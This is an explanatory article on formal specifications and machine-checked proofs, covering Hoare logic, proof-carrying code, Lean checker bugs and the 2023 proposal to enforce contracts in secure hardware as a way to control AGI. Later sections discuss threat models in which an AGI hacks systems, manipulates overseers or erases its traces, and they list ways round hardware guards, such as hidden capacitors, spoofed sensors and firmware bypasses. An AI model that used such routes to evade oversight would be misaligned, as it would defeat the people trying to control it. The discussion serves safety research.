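# Provable contracts for software and hardware: writing guarantees a system must meet and checking them by proof

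## What a provable contract is and how a proof is checked

A provable contract is a precise statement of what a computer system must do, or must never do, together with a machine-checked proof that the system keeps to it. The statement is in a formal language, in which every symbol has a fixed meaning, so that a small program can check the proof. Such a statement, called a specification, becomes a contract when it includes both what the system may assume and what it must then guarantee. Researchers have proved contracts for an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware), for processors and for aircraft collision avoidance, and some now want AI agents to supply a proof for each action before they take it. In a narrower sense, from a 2023 proposal, a provable contract is secure hardware that checks compliance before it acts.

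A system can have a valid proof and still be unsafe. The contract may require too little, the proof may assume something false about the machine or its surroundings, or the written requirement may differ from what its writers intended.

The method is nearly as old as the programmable computer. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces it to Alan Turing's 1949 paper on checking a large routine and to later papers by Robert Floyd (1967) and C. A. R. Hoare (1969). Hoare's notation is still the usual starting point.

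### A withdrawal from an account

Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, joined three things in one formula: a precondition, which must hold before a program starts; the program itself; and a postcondition, which must hold when the program ends. Programmers now call this a Hoare triple and put the two conditions in braces. Here is one for the withdrawal of an amount a from a bank account:

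{balance ≥ a} balance := balance − a {balance ≥ 0}

The sign := stands for assignment. The computer works out the right-hand side and stores the result under the name on the left. The contract means that if the account holds at least the amount a before the withdrawal, it is not overdrawn afterwards.

The proof runs backwards. Hoare's axiom of assignment rests on the observation that whatever is to be true of the stored value afterwards must already be true of the right-hand expression beforehand. So one takes the postcondition and writes "balance − a" wherever "balance" occurs:

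1. Wanted afterwards: balance ≥ 0
2. After the substitution: balance − a ≥ 0
3. Adding a to both sides: balance ≥ a

The third line is the weakest precondition, a concept Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1975. It is the least restrictive condition on the starting state that guarantees the program will end with the postcondition true. A triple holds exactly when its precondition implies the weakest precondition. Here the two are identical, so the proof is complete. A stricter precondition, such as balance ≥ a + 10, would also work. The calculation turns a question about a program into a question of logic, which software can try to answer without running the program.

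Now suppose the account holds 100 and somebody withdraws −50. The precondition holds, since 100 ≥ −50. The program computes 100 − (−50) and stores 150, which satisfies the postcondition, since 150 ≥ 0. The contract therefore allows a customer to make money by withdrawing a negative sum. The proof is correct, but the contract contains a specification error, which means that the statement proved is not what the contract's author meant. The author was thinking of positive amounts and never wrote that down.

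One could simply add a > 0 to the precondition. It is more instructive to repair the postcondition, because the flaw there is wider than the negative amount. A program that sets every balance to zero also satisfies "balance ≥ 0". Let B stand for the balance before the withdrawal, and let the new postcondition be

balance = B − a and 0 ≤ balance < B

The first part fixes the amount taken, and the second requires that the balance goes down without going below zero. The same substitution now gives 0 ≤ B − a < B, which simplifies to 0 < a ≤ B. The missing condition has come out of the calculation. The repaired contract reads:

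{balance = B and 0 < a ≤ balance} balance := balance − a {balance = B − a and 0 ≤ balance < B}

A request for −50 now violates the precondition, but the triple doesn't prevent such a request. Whoever writes the calling program must prove, or check at run time, that the amount is positive. The contract still doesn't specify whose account this is or whether any banknotes come out, and no calculation can supply a requirement that nobody has expressed in some form.

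A sound contract can also fail because the real system differs from the mathematics used to describe it. Suppose a deposit runs balance := balance + a and guarantees that the balance increases whenever a is positive. This is true for ordinary integers, but computers store numbers of limited size. Hoare illustrated the consequences with a toy machine whose only integers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the machine returns to zero after its largest number, then 3 + 1 = 0, and depositing 1 into a balance of 3 leaves nothing. If it stays at the largest number, then 3 + 1 = 3, and the deposit leaves the balance unchanged. A machine may also refuse to complete the operation, in which case the triple remains true because it describes only runs that end. Hoare proposed stating the machine's behaviour as an axiom and listing any such axiom among the program's preconditions.

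A model error occurs when the proof is correct but the real machine or its surroundings behave differently from the model, which is their mathematical description. Arithmetic is one source of model errors, and parallel execution is another. Suppose two cash machines each receive a request for 80 from an account that holds 100. Both check that 80 ≤ 100 before either subtracts, so both pay out. The triple for the withdrawal describes one program running alone, and Hoare listed parallel execution among the matters his rules did not cover.

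### Loops, invariants and behaviour over time

Assignments are easy to check, but loops are harder because the number of repetitions may depend on the input, so one cannot write out a substitution for each. The solution is an invariant, a condition that holds at every moment the contract covers. For a loop, those moments are before and after each repetition.

Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0. As long as y ≤ r, it takes y from r and adds 1 to q. For 17 divided by 5 the remainder goes 17, 12, 7, 2 while the quotient goes 0, 1, 2, 3. The invariant is

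x = r + y × q

The equation x = r + y × q holds at the start, when r is x and q is 0, because x = x + y × 0. Each repetition subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, which preserves the equation because (r − y) + y × (1 + q) = r + y × q. So it still holds when the loop stops, however many repetitions there were. The loop stops only when r < y, and together with the equation this means that q and r are the quotient and remainder.

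If y is 0, the program keeps subtracting 0 and never ends. The triple still holds, because it describes only the results of runs that end. For this reason, Hoare called his postcondition necessary but not sufficient for correctness. To prove that a loop ends, we also need a quantity that decreases with every repetition and cannot decrease forever. The remainder r is such a quantity here, provided that y > 0.

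Banks, kernels and aircraft are not supposed to end at all, so their contracts describe whole histories. Temporal logic adds two signs for the purpose: □ for "at every moment from now on" and ◇ for "at some moment, now or later". A safety property excludes something bad:

□ (balance ≥ 0)

One proves it much as one proves a loop invariant, by showing that the account starts with a balance of zero or more and that every permitted operation keeps it there. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens:

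□ (request → ◇ reply)

that is, whenever a customer makes a request, a reply follows sooner or later. A finite record can refute the safety property, for it is enough to point to the moment of the overdraft. No finite record refutes the liveness property, since the reply might still come. Authors who want a reply within five seconds should therefore write that down, and the requirement then becomes a safety property, with the sixth second as the bad event. Both sorts are necessary in most contracts. A bank computer that someone has unplugged never overdraws an account.

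### Refinement, and parts built separately

For a large system, the contract is often a second, simpler program. A bank's specification might treat an account as one number, while the real software might keep a long list of transactions across several disks and never store the balance. A refinement proof shows that the detailed system does nothing the simpler one forbids. One first states how the two correspond (the abstract balance is the sum of the listed transactions), then shows that every step of the detailed system either matches a permitted step of the simple one or leaves the abstract balance unchanged. Anything proved about all histories of the simple account, such as □ (balance ≥ 0), then carries over to the real one. The best-known proof of this type is for a real operating-system kernel, seL4.

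Refinement in this sense limits what a system may do but doesn't require it to do anything, so a system that does nothing passes. Showing that a system makes progress takes a separate proof.

Different people usually build the parts of a system, and they don't want to redo every proof when one part changes. Hoare proposed using the proof of a subroutine as a lemma in the proof of any program that calls it, so that a programmer could swap the subroutine for any other that meets the same conditions. In 1986 Bertrand Meyer described this arrangement in commercial terms. In what he called design by contract, which he built into his programming language Eiffel, the calling program is a client that must meet the precondition, and the subroutine is a supplier that must then deliver the postcondition. A replacement subroutine may assume less and guarantee more, but not the reverse. Languages with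 such contracts commonly check them while the program runs, and developers often switch the checks off in the released version. These checks catch violations only in the current run, whereas a proof rules them out in advance for every run the model covers.

The general form is the assume-guarantee contract, which states how a part will behave if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. For example, a cash machine guarantees to report every payment to the bank's ledger, assuming that the ledger approves only sums the account can cover. The ledger guarantees to approve only such sums, assuming that the cash machine reports every payment. Each guarantee depends on the other, so simply combining them gives a circular argument. If both parts misbehave from the outset, neither has broken its contract, because neither assumption was true. The usual solution is to argue step by step. Each part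 must keep its guarantee at the next step as long as the other has kept its own up to now, so if both start correctly, both guarantees hold at every step. This works for safety properties. It does not in general work for liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, because each part may wait forever for the other to act first.

### Finding a proof and checking it

Testing, model checking and proof differ in how many cases they cover. A tester runs the program on chosen inputs and, as Hoare described it, comes to believe after enough successes that it will always work. A model checker explores every state that a finite model can reach and reports a path to any forbidden one, so the number of states limits what it can check. A proof uses the symbols balance and a instead of particular numbers, so it covers all their values at once. None of the three would have exposed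 the flaw in the withdrawal contract. For example, a test with a = −50 passes because the resulting balance, 150, is not below zero.

Almost all the work in a proof is finding it. Somebody has to think of the invariant, and no routine procedure produces a suitable one for every loop. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) explain in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* that, because of the incompleteness results of Gödel and Turing, no theorem prover of bounded size is general enough, so people keep adding features to their provers, which end up large and ugly. Checking a proof only requires confirming that each line follows from its justification. Hoare's proof for the division program has twelve lines, each listed with the axiom or rule that justifies it, so a reader could check it with no idea why the program works.

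Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle exploit this difference. In Lean, a large and extensible body of code translates what the user writes into a minimal logical language and helps to search for proofs. A small program called the kernel then checks the result step by step. *Trust*, a guide to what Lean's users rely on, explains that nobody has to trust the search programs, however complicated they are, because their output must still pass the kernel. The same holds when an AI model writes the proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes as too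 much for any human to digest. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda, a separately written checker, verified the entire exported proof in under 28 minutes.

Proof-carrying code puts the same difference to practical use between parties who do not trust each other. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had an operating system in mind that must run a program from an unknown source. A digital signature would show only who wrote the program, and honest people make mistakes. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, sets out the procedure in full:

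1. The recipient, or code consumer, publishes a safety policy. It lists the operations a foreign program may carry out, the precondition of each, and the conditions that must hold when control passes between the program and its host.
2. The code producer compiles the program and supplies the loop invariants. A fixed procedure then works backwards through the machine code, much as in the withdrawal example, and yields a single logical formula whose truth guarantees safety. The producer proves the formula and attaches the proof to the code.
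3. The consumer computes the formula afresh from the code that actually arrived, and checks that the attached proof proves it.
4. If the check succeeds, the consumer runs the program as often as it likes, with no further checks during the run.

The producer does all the hard work, and does it only once. If an attacker alters the code or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered program is also safe. Safe means only that the program obeys the published policy. Necula applied the method to packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application needs, and even a filter that wrongly discards every packet could have a valid safety proof.

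### What remains to be trusted

The trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. Appel and colleagues tried to find out how small it could be. For proof-carrying code on the Sparc, a processor of the time, they needed fewer than 2,700 lines, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 for various systems that ran Java programs. The size matters because early web browsers with Java had shown about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. Most of the lines in the Sparc checker, 1,865, are the specification. More than half of the specification describes what the processor's instructions do, and only 105 lines define what "safe" means.

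For Appel and colleagues, the producer supplies only the proof. The recipient must fix the axioms, since a single bad axiom can make every statement provable, and must also fix the theorem and every definition it uses, since otherwise an adversary could prove something irrelevant. Confidence in the running system also depends on the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. According to *Trust*, a proof about a program written in Lean depends on the kernel, but extending the conclusion to the compiled program requires trusting the compilers as well. Hoare foresaw proofs for the compiler and the circuits too, after which confidence would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

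Proof checkers have bugs too. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. According to an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof three days later to a short proof of "False", from which anything follows, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a different fault, from September, that made Lean's editor put its marks of approval beside a few lines of nonsense. The cause was a low-level function for splitting text, and the security firm stresses that the kernel's soundness was not at issue. The code that must be trusted therefore includes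 more than the small kernel.

The obvious precaution is to run a second checker, written by other people in another programming language. Lean now ships with five kernels, and The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends running several of them on any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI output. *Trust* pictures the checkers as overlapping circles, where only the region shared by all of them has to be free of errors. This is strong protection against honest mistakes, because two teams seldom make the same mistake in the same place. But an adversary can exploit a different bug in each checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) reports that nanoda did not share the July bug, but that Kumar had found an unrelated one in nanoda and could write a single false proof that used both. Two of the five kernels, con-leche and con-ron,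 come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes. These formal proofs are a considerable gain, though they have a trusted base too.

Using more proof checkers does not catch an error in the specification. The Lean Language Reference states that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. Lean's tool for hostile proofs, comparator, therefore has the recipient write the theorem in a separate file, then confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that theorem. Someone still has to read the file to check that the theorem is the intended one. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that humans should do this job because checking a statement takes far less work than checking an argument, and warns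 that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check by reading. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had just published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean", starting with whether the statement is the right one. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* answers that question by pointing out that the definition fits on one line, that it was already in Lean's shared library of mathematics, and that Alpöge had not written it. Software contracts rarely have that advantage. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what the hypothesis says, but Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone must specify how an application should behave before anyone can verify it. Metz also notes that designers cannot anticipate everything that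 will go wrong once real people use the application.

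## The 2023 proposal to put contracts into secure hardware

Someone who wants to run a dangerous program can skip the check that proof-carrying code relies on. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, proposed building the check into the machine so that its owner cannot skip it. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro founded the research organisation Beneficial AI Research. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think at a level comparable to humans.

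Most work on AI safety at the time tried to train models to behave well. Tegmark and Omohundro thought this valuable but insufficient, because anyone who obtains a copy of a model can retrain it to behave badly. They assumed that every AGI would be as good at hacking as the best human hackers, and that some would be malicious or serve malicious people. They therefore wanted to protect the equipment through which an AI can do harm, such as DNA synthesis machines, drones and the chips on which AI itself runs. A proof is useful against such an adversary because it can be checked without trusting its source.

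### Five kinds of object

The proposal has a vocabulary of its own:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provably compliant system | Hardware, software, a social arrangement or a mixture of these that provably meets a formal specification | An operating system with a proof of correctness |
| Provably compliant hardware | Hardware that provably meets a formal specification | A lock that opens if, and only if, someone uses the correct key |
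| Proof-carrying code | Software that supplies, on demand, a proof that it meets a formal specification | A program with a proof that it stays within its own memory |
| Provable contract | Secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before it allows an action | The guard on a DNA synthesis machine |
| Provable meta-contract | Secure hardware that controls how people create and change provable contracts | A voting rule for updates |

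The proposal uses "contract" to mean a device that enforces a specification, whereas Meyer used it to mean the specification itself, a statement about a program.

In a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models, for example, the provable contract is the secure part of the chip that controls which programs may run. It makes the whole processor provably compliant hardware. Any program it allows to run is proof-carrying code, often assembled from subroutines with their own proofs. A higher-level meta-contract determines who may change the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that such hardware would be like a law of physics for the software, because a program could not break the rules, just as a physical machine cannot run forever without energy.

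The proposal would also use several contracts against the same threat. A terrorist group that wants to spread a virus might need an AI to design it, GPUs to run the AI, a machine to make the DNA and drones to release it. With a contract at each stage, the group would have to defeat all of them. Nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories would get contracts first, followed by GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

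### A program asks a GPU to run it

Suppose the rule for a GPU is that a program may write only to the memory set aside for it and may send nothing over the network. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the components and leave the exact protocol open, but a request would go roughly like this:

1. A developer, or an AI, writes the program and finds a proof that it obeys the rule.
2. The developer sends the program and the proof to the GPU.
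3. The secure part of the chip, which holds the rule, checks the proof against the program that has actually arrived.
4. It also checks conditions that no proof about the program can settle. For example, the program may have an expiry date, the GPU may have permission to operate only in certain places, and a regulator may have to supply a valid digital token.
5. If every check succeeds, the GPU runs the program and remembers that the proof was valid. Otherwise it runs nothing.

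Remembering the result saves time, because the proof stays valid as long as neither the program nor the rule changes. The date, place and token still need checking each time. In the notation of temporal logic, the GPU's contract is

□ (run(p) → proved(p) and permitted(p))

that is, whenever the GPU runs a program p, somebody has proved that p obeys the rule and p currently has permission. A GPU that never runs anything satisfies this formula, so a buyer would want a second contract that obliges the chip to run what qualifies. A refusal also reveals little about the program, which may be perfectly safe even though nobody has found a proof.

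Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inside of a language model too messy for easy verification. They expect neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, which other AI tools would then extract and rewrite as ordinary code with proofs. But this requires training and running an unproved network, which a strict GPU would block. A weaker rule might allow it if the training program carried a proof that the network's output stays in a sealed area of memory, whatever the network computes. That proof would not cover what happens once people read the output and act on it.

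The 2023 proposal's forecast about proofs has held up much better than its forecast about neural networks. The best systems it could cite proved about 83 per cent of the theorems in a standard collection. Three years later, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the AI model Claude. However, the leading models are still neural networks, and nobody has turned one into verified code.

### Smart contracts, and who would write the rules

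Provable contracts generalise smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro traces the term "smart contract" to Nick Szabo, who in 1997 described contracts that hardware or software would enforce instead of the law. On the Ethereum blockchain, smart contracts carry out payments when certain conditions hold. A smart contract must spell out what to do in every situation, whereas a provable contract only has to state a constraint. Participants propose actions, each with a proof that it meets the constraint, and the contract carries out an action if and only if its proof is valid.

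In an auction, for example, a smart contract contains the procedure for collecting bids and finding the winner. A provable contract could instead require only that the item go to the highest bidder. An untrusted AI could then choose the winner by any method, as long as it proved that no bid was higher. Omohundro would let blockchains as well as secure hardware check the proofs, and would use cryptographic techniques to compress a long proof into a short certificate. Some of these techniques produce "zero-knowledge" proofs, which can be checked without revealing the secret information behind them.

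Extending contracts from ledgers to machines is harder than it looks. On a blockchain, a balance is whatever the ledger records, so the contract operates directly on what it governs. A drone's altitude exists independently of any record, and the contract has access only to a sensor reading.

Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to write the constraints with the help of AI. They compare the arrangement to drug regulation, where a company must satisfy government-appointed experts before it sells a medicine. Society would agree on the safety standards, and the hardware would enforce them automatically. In his later essay, Omohundro suggests that bodies such as NIST, the US standards institute, could write contracts for common security properties, which many users would share. For other fields, he would have AI translate existing manuals and textbooks into formal language. The formal version of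 a text is typically 4 to 10 times as long as the original, so a 300-page safety manual would become the equivalent of 1,200 to 3,000 pages. Someone would have to confirm that the translation preserves the manual's meaning.

Meta-contracts govern changes to other contracts. Suppose one bars drones from flying within 5 kilometres of an airport. A city could adopt a contract with a limit of 8 kilometres, because a drone that obeys it provably obeys the general rule too. It could not adopt a limit of 3 kilometres. At the highest level, Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a meta-contract that encodes basic human values, which would be far harder to write than a distance limit.

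A meta-contract could also set a voting procedure for changing the rules. If nine people hold keys and any six can approve a change, an attacker who controls six keys can rewrite the rules, and one who controls four can block every change, including urgent repairs. With n keys and a threshold of k, rewriting takes k keys and blocking takes n − k + 1. These add up to n + 1, so each extra key required to rewrite the rules means one fewer is needed to block a change. A proof can establish that the device counts the votes correctly, but the choice of threshold is political.

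### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

The subtitle of the 2023 paper calls provable safety the only path to controllable AGI. Tegmark and Omohundro base this claim on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which is about first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". Given a list of axioms, an interpretation is a way of assigning meanings to the symbols that makes every axiom true. The theorem states that any statement true under every interpretation can be proved from the axioms. So if a statement has no proof, it is false under at least one interpretation. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computers have only a finite number of states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find.

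The theorem alone does not show that every property without a proof can be violated, because the interpretation that makes the statement false may not describe the actual machine. Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem shows that this happens. A program with unlimited memory could search for a contradiction in the usual axioms of arithmetic and sound an alarm if it found one. If the axioms are consistent, the alarm will never sound, but nobody can prove this from those axioms.

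The argument therefore works because the number of states is finite. For example, suppose a machine has four states, 0, 1, 2 and 3, starts in state 0 and must never reach state 3. Anyone may press its button at any time. The button takes it from 0 to 2 and from 2 back to 0, so it can only ever be in state 0 or 2. This list of two states is a proof of safety, because it contains the starting state, no press leads out of it and 3 is not on it. If the machine is rewired so that the button takes it from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 3, the sequence 0, 2, 1, 3 is a violation. The same procedure works for any finite machine that we can describe completely. Following every possible step until no new states appear produces either a path to the forbidden state or a list that proves there is none. Within such a model, Tegmark and Omohundro are right, even without relying on Gödel.

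In practice the list may be far too long to write down. One kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. A short invariant can often replace the list (in the example, "the state is even"), but someone has to find it, so a failed search for a proof is weak evidence of a flaw.

A violation can also exist but be practically impossible to find. A lock with a secret 256-bit key opens for anyone who guesses the key, so the claim "nobody can open it without being told the key" is false and cannot be proved. But the chance of a correct guess is about 1 in 10^77. Cryptographers prove the weaker claim that an attacker with limited computing power has a negligible chance of success, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard. The proposal calls for proofs about hardware in the same style, and lists the verification of probabilistic programs among the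 problems still to solve. The proposed scheme itself relies on signatures and keys, so it needs these weaker guarantees and could not meet the all-or-nothing standard of the completeness argument.

A further difficulty is that the finite list of states describes a model of the device, and the physical device can have states that the model omits. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone hides an extra capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. The chip's design doesn't include the capacitor's charge, so even a correct proof about the design doesn't cover it. Omohundro gives the example of "row hammer" attacks, in which certain patterns of memory access flip bits that the program never touched. He would require a proof that software avoids those patterns. This is a good remedy once somebody has discovered the effect and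 added it to the model.

A model can also be wrong by allowing behaviour that the real system cannot produce. For example, a cautious engineer might let a furnace's modelled temperature jump to any value at any moment. The model would then include dangerous jumps, perhaps from 20 to 900 degrees within a millisecond, that no real furnace could make, so the safety property could not be proved even though the furnace is safe. Without separate evidence that the model fits the device, neither a proof in the model nor the lack of one establishes whether the device is safe. The paper's appendix comes close to this point when it describes bounding the error between a physical system and its computational approximation as a key challenge.

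### Tamper detection and sensors

Proofs offer no protection if someone can open the chip and rewire the part that checks them. Many groups are developing tamper-resistant chips, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite two existing products, Apple's Secure Enclave and Intel's Software Guard Extensions, that keep secrets in a protected part of a processor. They propose adding sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure. A precise contract would specify when the device warns the rest of the network and when it deletes sensitive information.

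The deletion is called zeroisation. Suppose a DNA synthesis machine accepts only orders that its security chip has approved with a secret key. If an intruder drills into the casing, a sensor detects the change in pressure and the chip erases the key, so the machine can no longer accept orders. The authors suggest a physical version, in which a laboratory device destroys dangerous chemicals or biological material when it detects a break-in. They accept that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any hardware, but aim to prevent the attacker from taking control of it.

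This protection also lets an attacker who only wants to stop the machine do so by setting off the alarm, a risk the authors acknowledge. A sensitive alarm might erase the key if the crate is dropped during delivery, while a less sensitive one might miss someone drilling carefully. Ideally, the authors would like a proof that the device detects every physically possible attack. Stating that theorem would require a description of all such attacks, and the hidden capacitor shows how easily a list can leave one out.

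Sensors have a similar problem, since an attacker might hack a single camera and alter its video. Tegmark and Omohundro propose comparing several sensors and attaching cryptographic signatures to their readings. A signature establishes which device produced a reading and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the reading is true, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen. One application the paper suggests is "geofenced" AI, where a GPU works only in permitted locations according to a built-in GPS module. If somebody broadcasts false satellite signals, the module can calculate correctly and still report the wrong country. Comparing sensors makes such deception harder, assuming an attacker cannot fool all of them at once.

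The appendix lists thirteen areas of unfinished work. Several are software problems, such as automating proofs and extracting algorithms from neural networks, and one is governance. Five concern physical systems: a general framework for compliant hardware, formal models of tamper detection, trustworthy sensors, chips that inspectors can examine for hidden flaws, and networks that survive attacks. AI has made rapid progress on finding proofs, but better proof search cannot detect a hidden flaw in a chip, such as an extra capacitor.

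### The Caliptra flaw

Caliptra, an open-source design for a root of trust, shows how the base of such a system can fail. A root of trust is the part of a chip that checks other software before the chip runs it. Companies build Caliptra into larger chips for data centres, and *Verifying a Caliptra Boot-FSM Bug with mununu* (Cerrutti, 2026) lists Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA as contributors. PUFsecurity (2026), which sells components for such chips, says Caliptra is meant to give every chip in a cloud server a verifiable identity and a trusted way to start. Caliptra does not check mathematical proofs about AI programs, but a GPU that did so would need something like it to make sure that the proof-checking software was genuine.

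Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) described tests in which AI models searched for logic bugs, places where software breaks the often unwritten rules of how it should work. The researchers used a benchmark of known bugs and also looked for new ones. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS*, an AI agent reviewing the code found a flaw in how Caliptra updates its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. This could allow the root of trust to run firmware that it had not verified. The developers had patched the flaw by the time Anthropic published.

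Two entries in public vulnerability databases show how an update can go wrong in this way, though it is not clear that either is the flaw Anthropic found. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* describes a case in which Caliptra verifies new firmware in a temporary storage area and then loads it, without checking that the address it receives for this area is correct. An attacker who already controls another processor on the chip can supply a different address and change the firmware after the check but before the loading. This is the same mistake as when the two cash machines both check the balance before either subtracts from it. Caliptra also still reports the digital fingerprint of the firmware it verified, so anyone who asks the chip what it is running gets a false answer.

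Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) describes a simpler error. Part of the firmware mishandled a function's result, which let an update bypass verification. A GPU that checks proofs could fail in the same way if its proof checker correctly rejected a program but the surrounding code ran it anyway.

An attacker who replaces the firmware beneath a proof checker can make the new firmware approve everything, without a false proof or a bug in the logic. Every GPU with the same root of trust may have the same weakness. If owners share one open design, many people can inspect it and everyone benefits from a repair, but each mistake also affects many owners.

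A proof might have prevented the flaw in the NVD entry. It would have to show that the firmware loaded is identical, bit for bit, to the firmware verified, using a model in which another processor can change the memory between verification and loading. If the model assumed that the memory could not change, the proof would succeed but the attack would still work.

The size of the hardware design also matters. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker of only 300 lines, short enough for a person to understand, but it would need to run on hardware of Caliptra's size. Caspia Technologies (2026) counts more than 300,000 lines in the description of Caliptra's circuits. It also reports 10 critical findings and over 50 high-priority ones, although the company sells the tool that produced them and has disclosed few details.

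Designers might make the root of trust impossible to update because attackers may abuse an update mechanism, but then they can never fully repair mistakes in it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* reports a flaw in the code that runs first when an iPhone starts. Nobody can change that code after manufacture, so the affected phones will always have the flaw, though an attacker needs the phone in hand to exploit it.

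### Dickson's objection and Omohundro's answer

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson raises the gap between models and the physical world as a general objection. A proof derives consequences from a complete set of rules, and biology has no such set. Even if it did, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to prove, for example, that a given DNA sequence will never harm anyone. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. He also argues that a proof about a distant machine is of little use unless people continually inspect the machine in person to confirm that it is still the one described.

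Omohundro replies to such objections that the rules do not have to predict everything that happens in the world. He expects the first contracts to be digital versions of rules people already follow, such as those for biohazard laboratories, and believes fairly coarse rules would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. But he accepts that deciding which actions to guard, and by what rules, is difficult and essential.

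Dickson's objection and the 2023 paper largely concern different contracts. Guaranteeing that a machine never produces anything harmful would require the biology that Dickson considers out of reach. It is feasible to guarantee that the machine produces only sequences on an approved list, because a chip can compare two strings of letters exactly. However, this second contract leaves the biological judgement to the people who compile the list, and it doesn't cover what customers do with approved material after it leaves the machine. Dickson's point about inspection applies to both contracts, since either is worthless if somebody has bypassed the chip. His objection therefore counts heavily against the 2023 paper's promise of guaranteed safety, but much less against using such contracts as reliable locks on particular machines.

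### Control over the contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro want to avoid leaving dangerous decisions to small groups of people, whom an AGI could persuade, bribe or blackmail. Yet some of their own applications create such a group. In one, GPUs need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working. A regulator would issue the tokens to an approved project, which would pass them on to its machines. If the tokens expire quickly, the issuer can shut down every AI system that depends on them by no longer issuing them.

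Such a switch would be valuable in an emergency, but it would also let a government shut down its critics' computers, or let a company with influence over the regulator shut down its competitors'. Proof checking would not prevent this, because a proof can show that a system follows a rule but not that the rule is just. The authors acknowledge part of this danger, pointing out that companies have become increasingly successful at capturing their regulators. They warn that no amount of technical safety work will suffice if the first company to build superintelligence captures its government. Their remedy, one of the least developed parts of the proposal, is a research programme on "provably compliant governance", which would design incentives for people and organisations as carefully as specifications for machines.

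Automatic enforcement also removes a safeguard of ordinary law, which is that a court can excuse a pilot who breaks a rule to save lives. A plane that cannot break the rule will make an exception only if whoever wrote the contract anticipated the emergency. Adding an override for unexpected cases gives attackers one more thing to exploit.

### Contracts in place of liability

Omohundro later applied the idea to law. Under liability law, people harmed by a product can sue its maker, which gives the maker a reason to make it safe. Omohundro thinks this can work for present AI but not for AGI, which could break into computers, erase the records of what it did and hide where it came from. Anyone can also modify a freely available model on a home computer and use it anonymously.

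Anonymity can remove a company's financial incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a precaution costing 20 million dollars would prevent an accident that is otherwise certain to cause 100 million dollars of damage. A company that expects to pay for the damage will take the precaution. But if there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone traces the accident to the company, its expected bill falls to 10 million dollars, which is less than the precaution costs.

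To make AI easier to trace, Omohundro suggests that social media sites, cloud providers and robot makers could require a signed record of where each model or piece of content came from. But he would rather prevent harm than assign blame for it. He rejects the common proposal to keep a human in the loop, because he thinks people are too slow to supervise an AGI and that it could manipulate them. He argues that people should instead define the rules in advance, in provable contracts that mediate between the AGI and whatever it acts on.

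Contracts in secure hardware would prevent some harms that no lawsuit could undo, but only where that hardware controls access. Omohundro accepts that people with untracked computers will run whatever models they like, and relies on contracts at the places where those models try to act. The contracts would not stop a model from attacking an old server that lacks this protection.

Liability can also deal with harms that nobody foresaw. A judge can find a company careless after an accident even if no rule mentioned its mistake, whereas a provable contract can enforce only what somebody has stated precisely beforehand. Omohundro expects that provable contracts will have to be integrated with the legal system, as lawyers are now trying to do with smart contracts. If a machine obeys its contract exactly and still injures someone, a court will have to decide whether the maker, the owner or the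 author of the contract should pay.

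## The seL4 operating-system kernel

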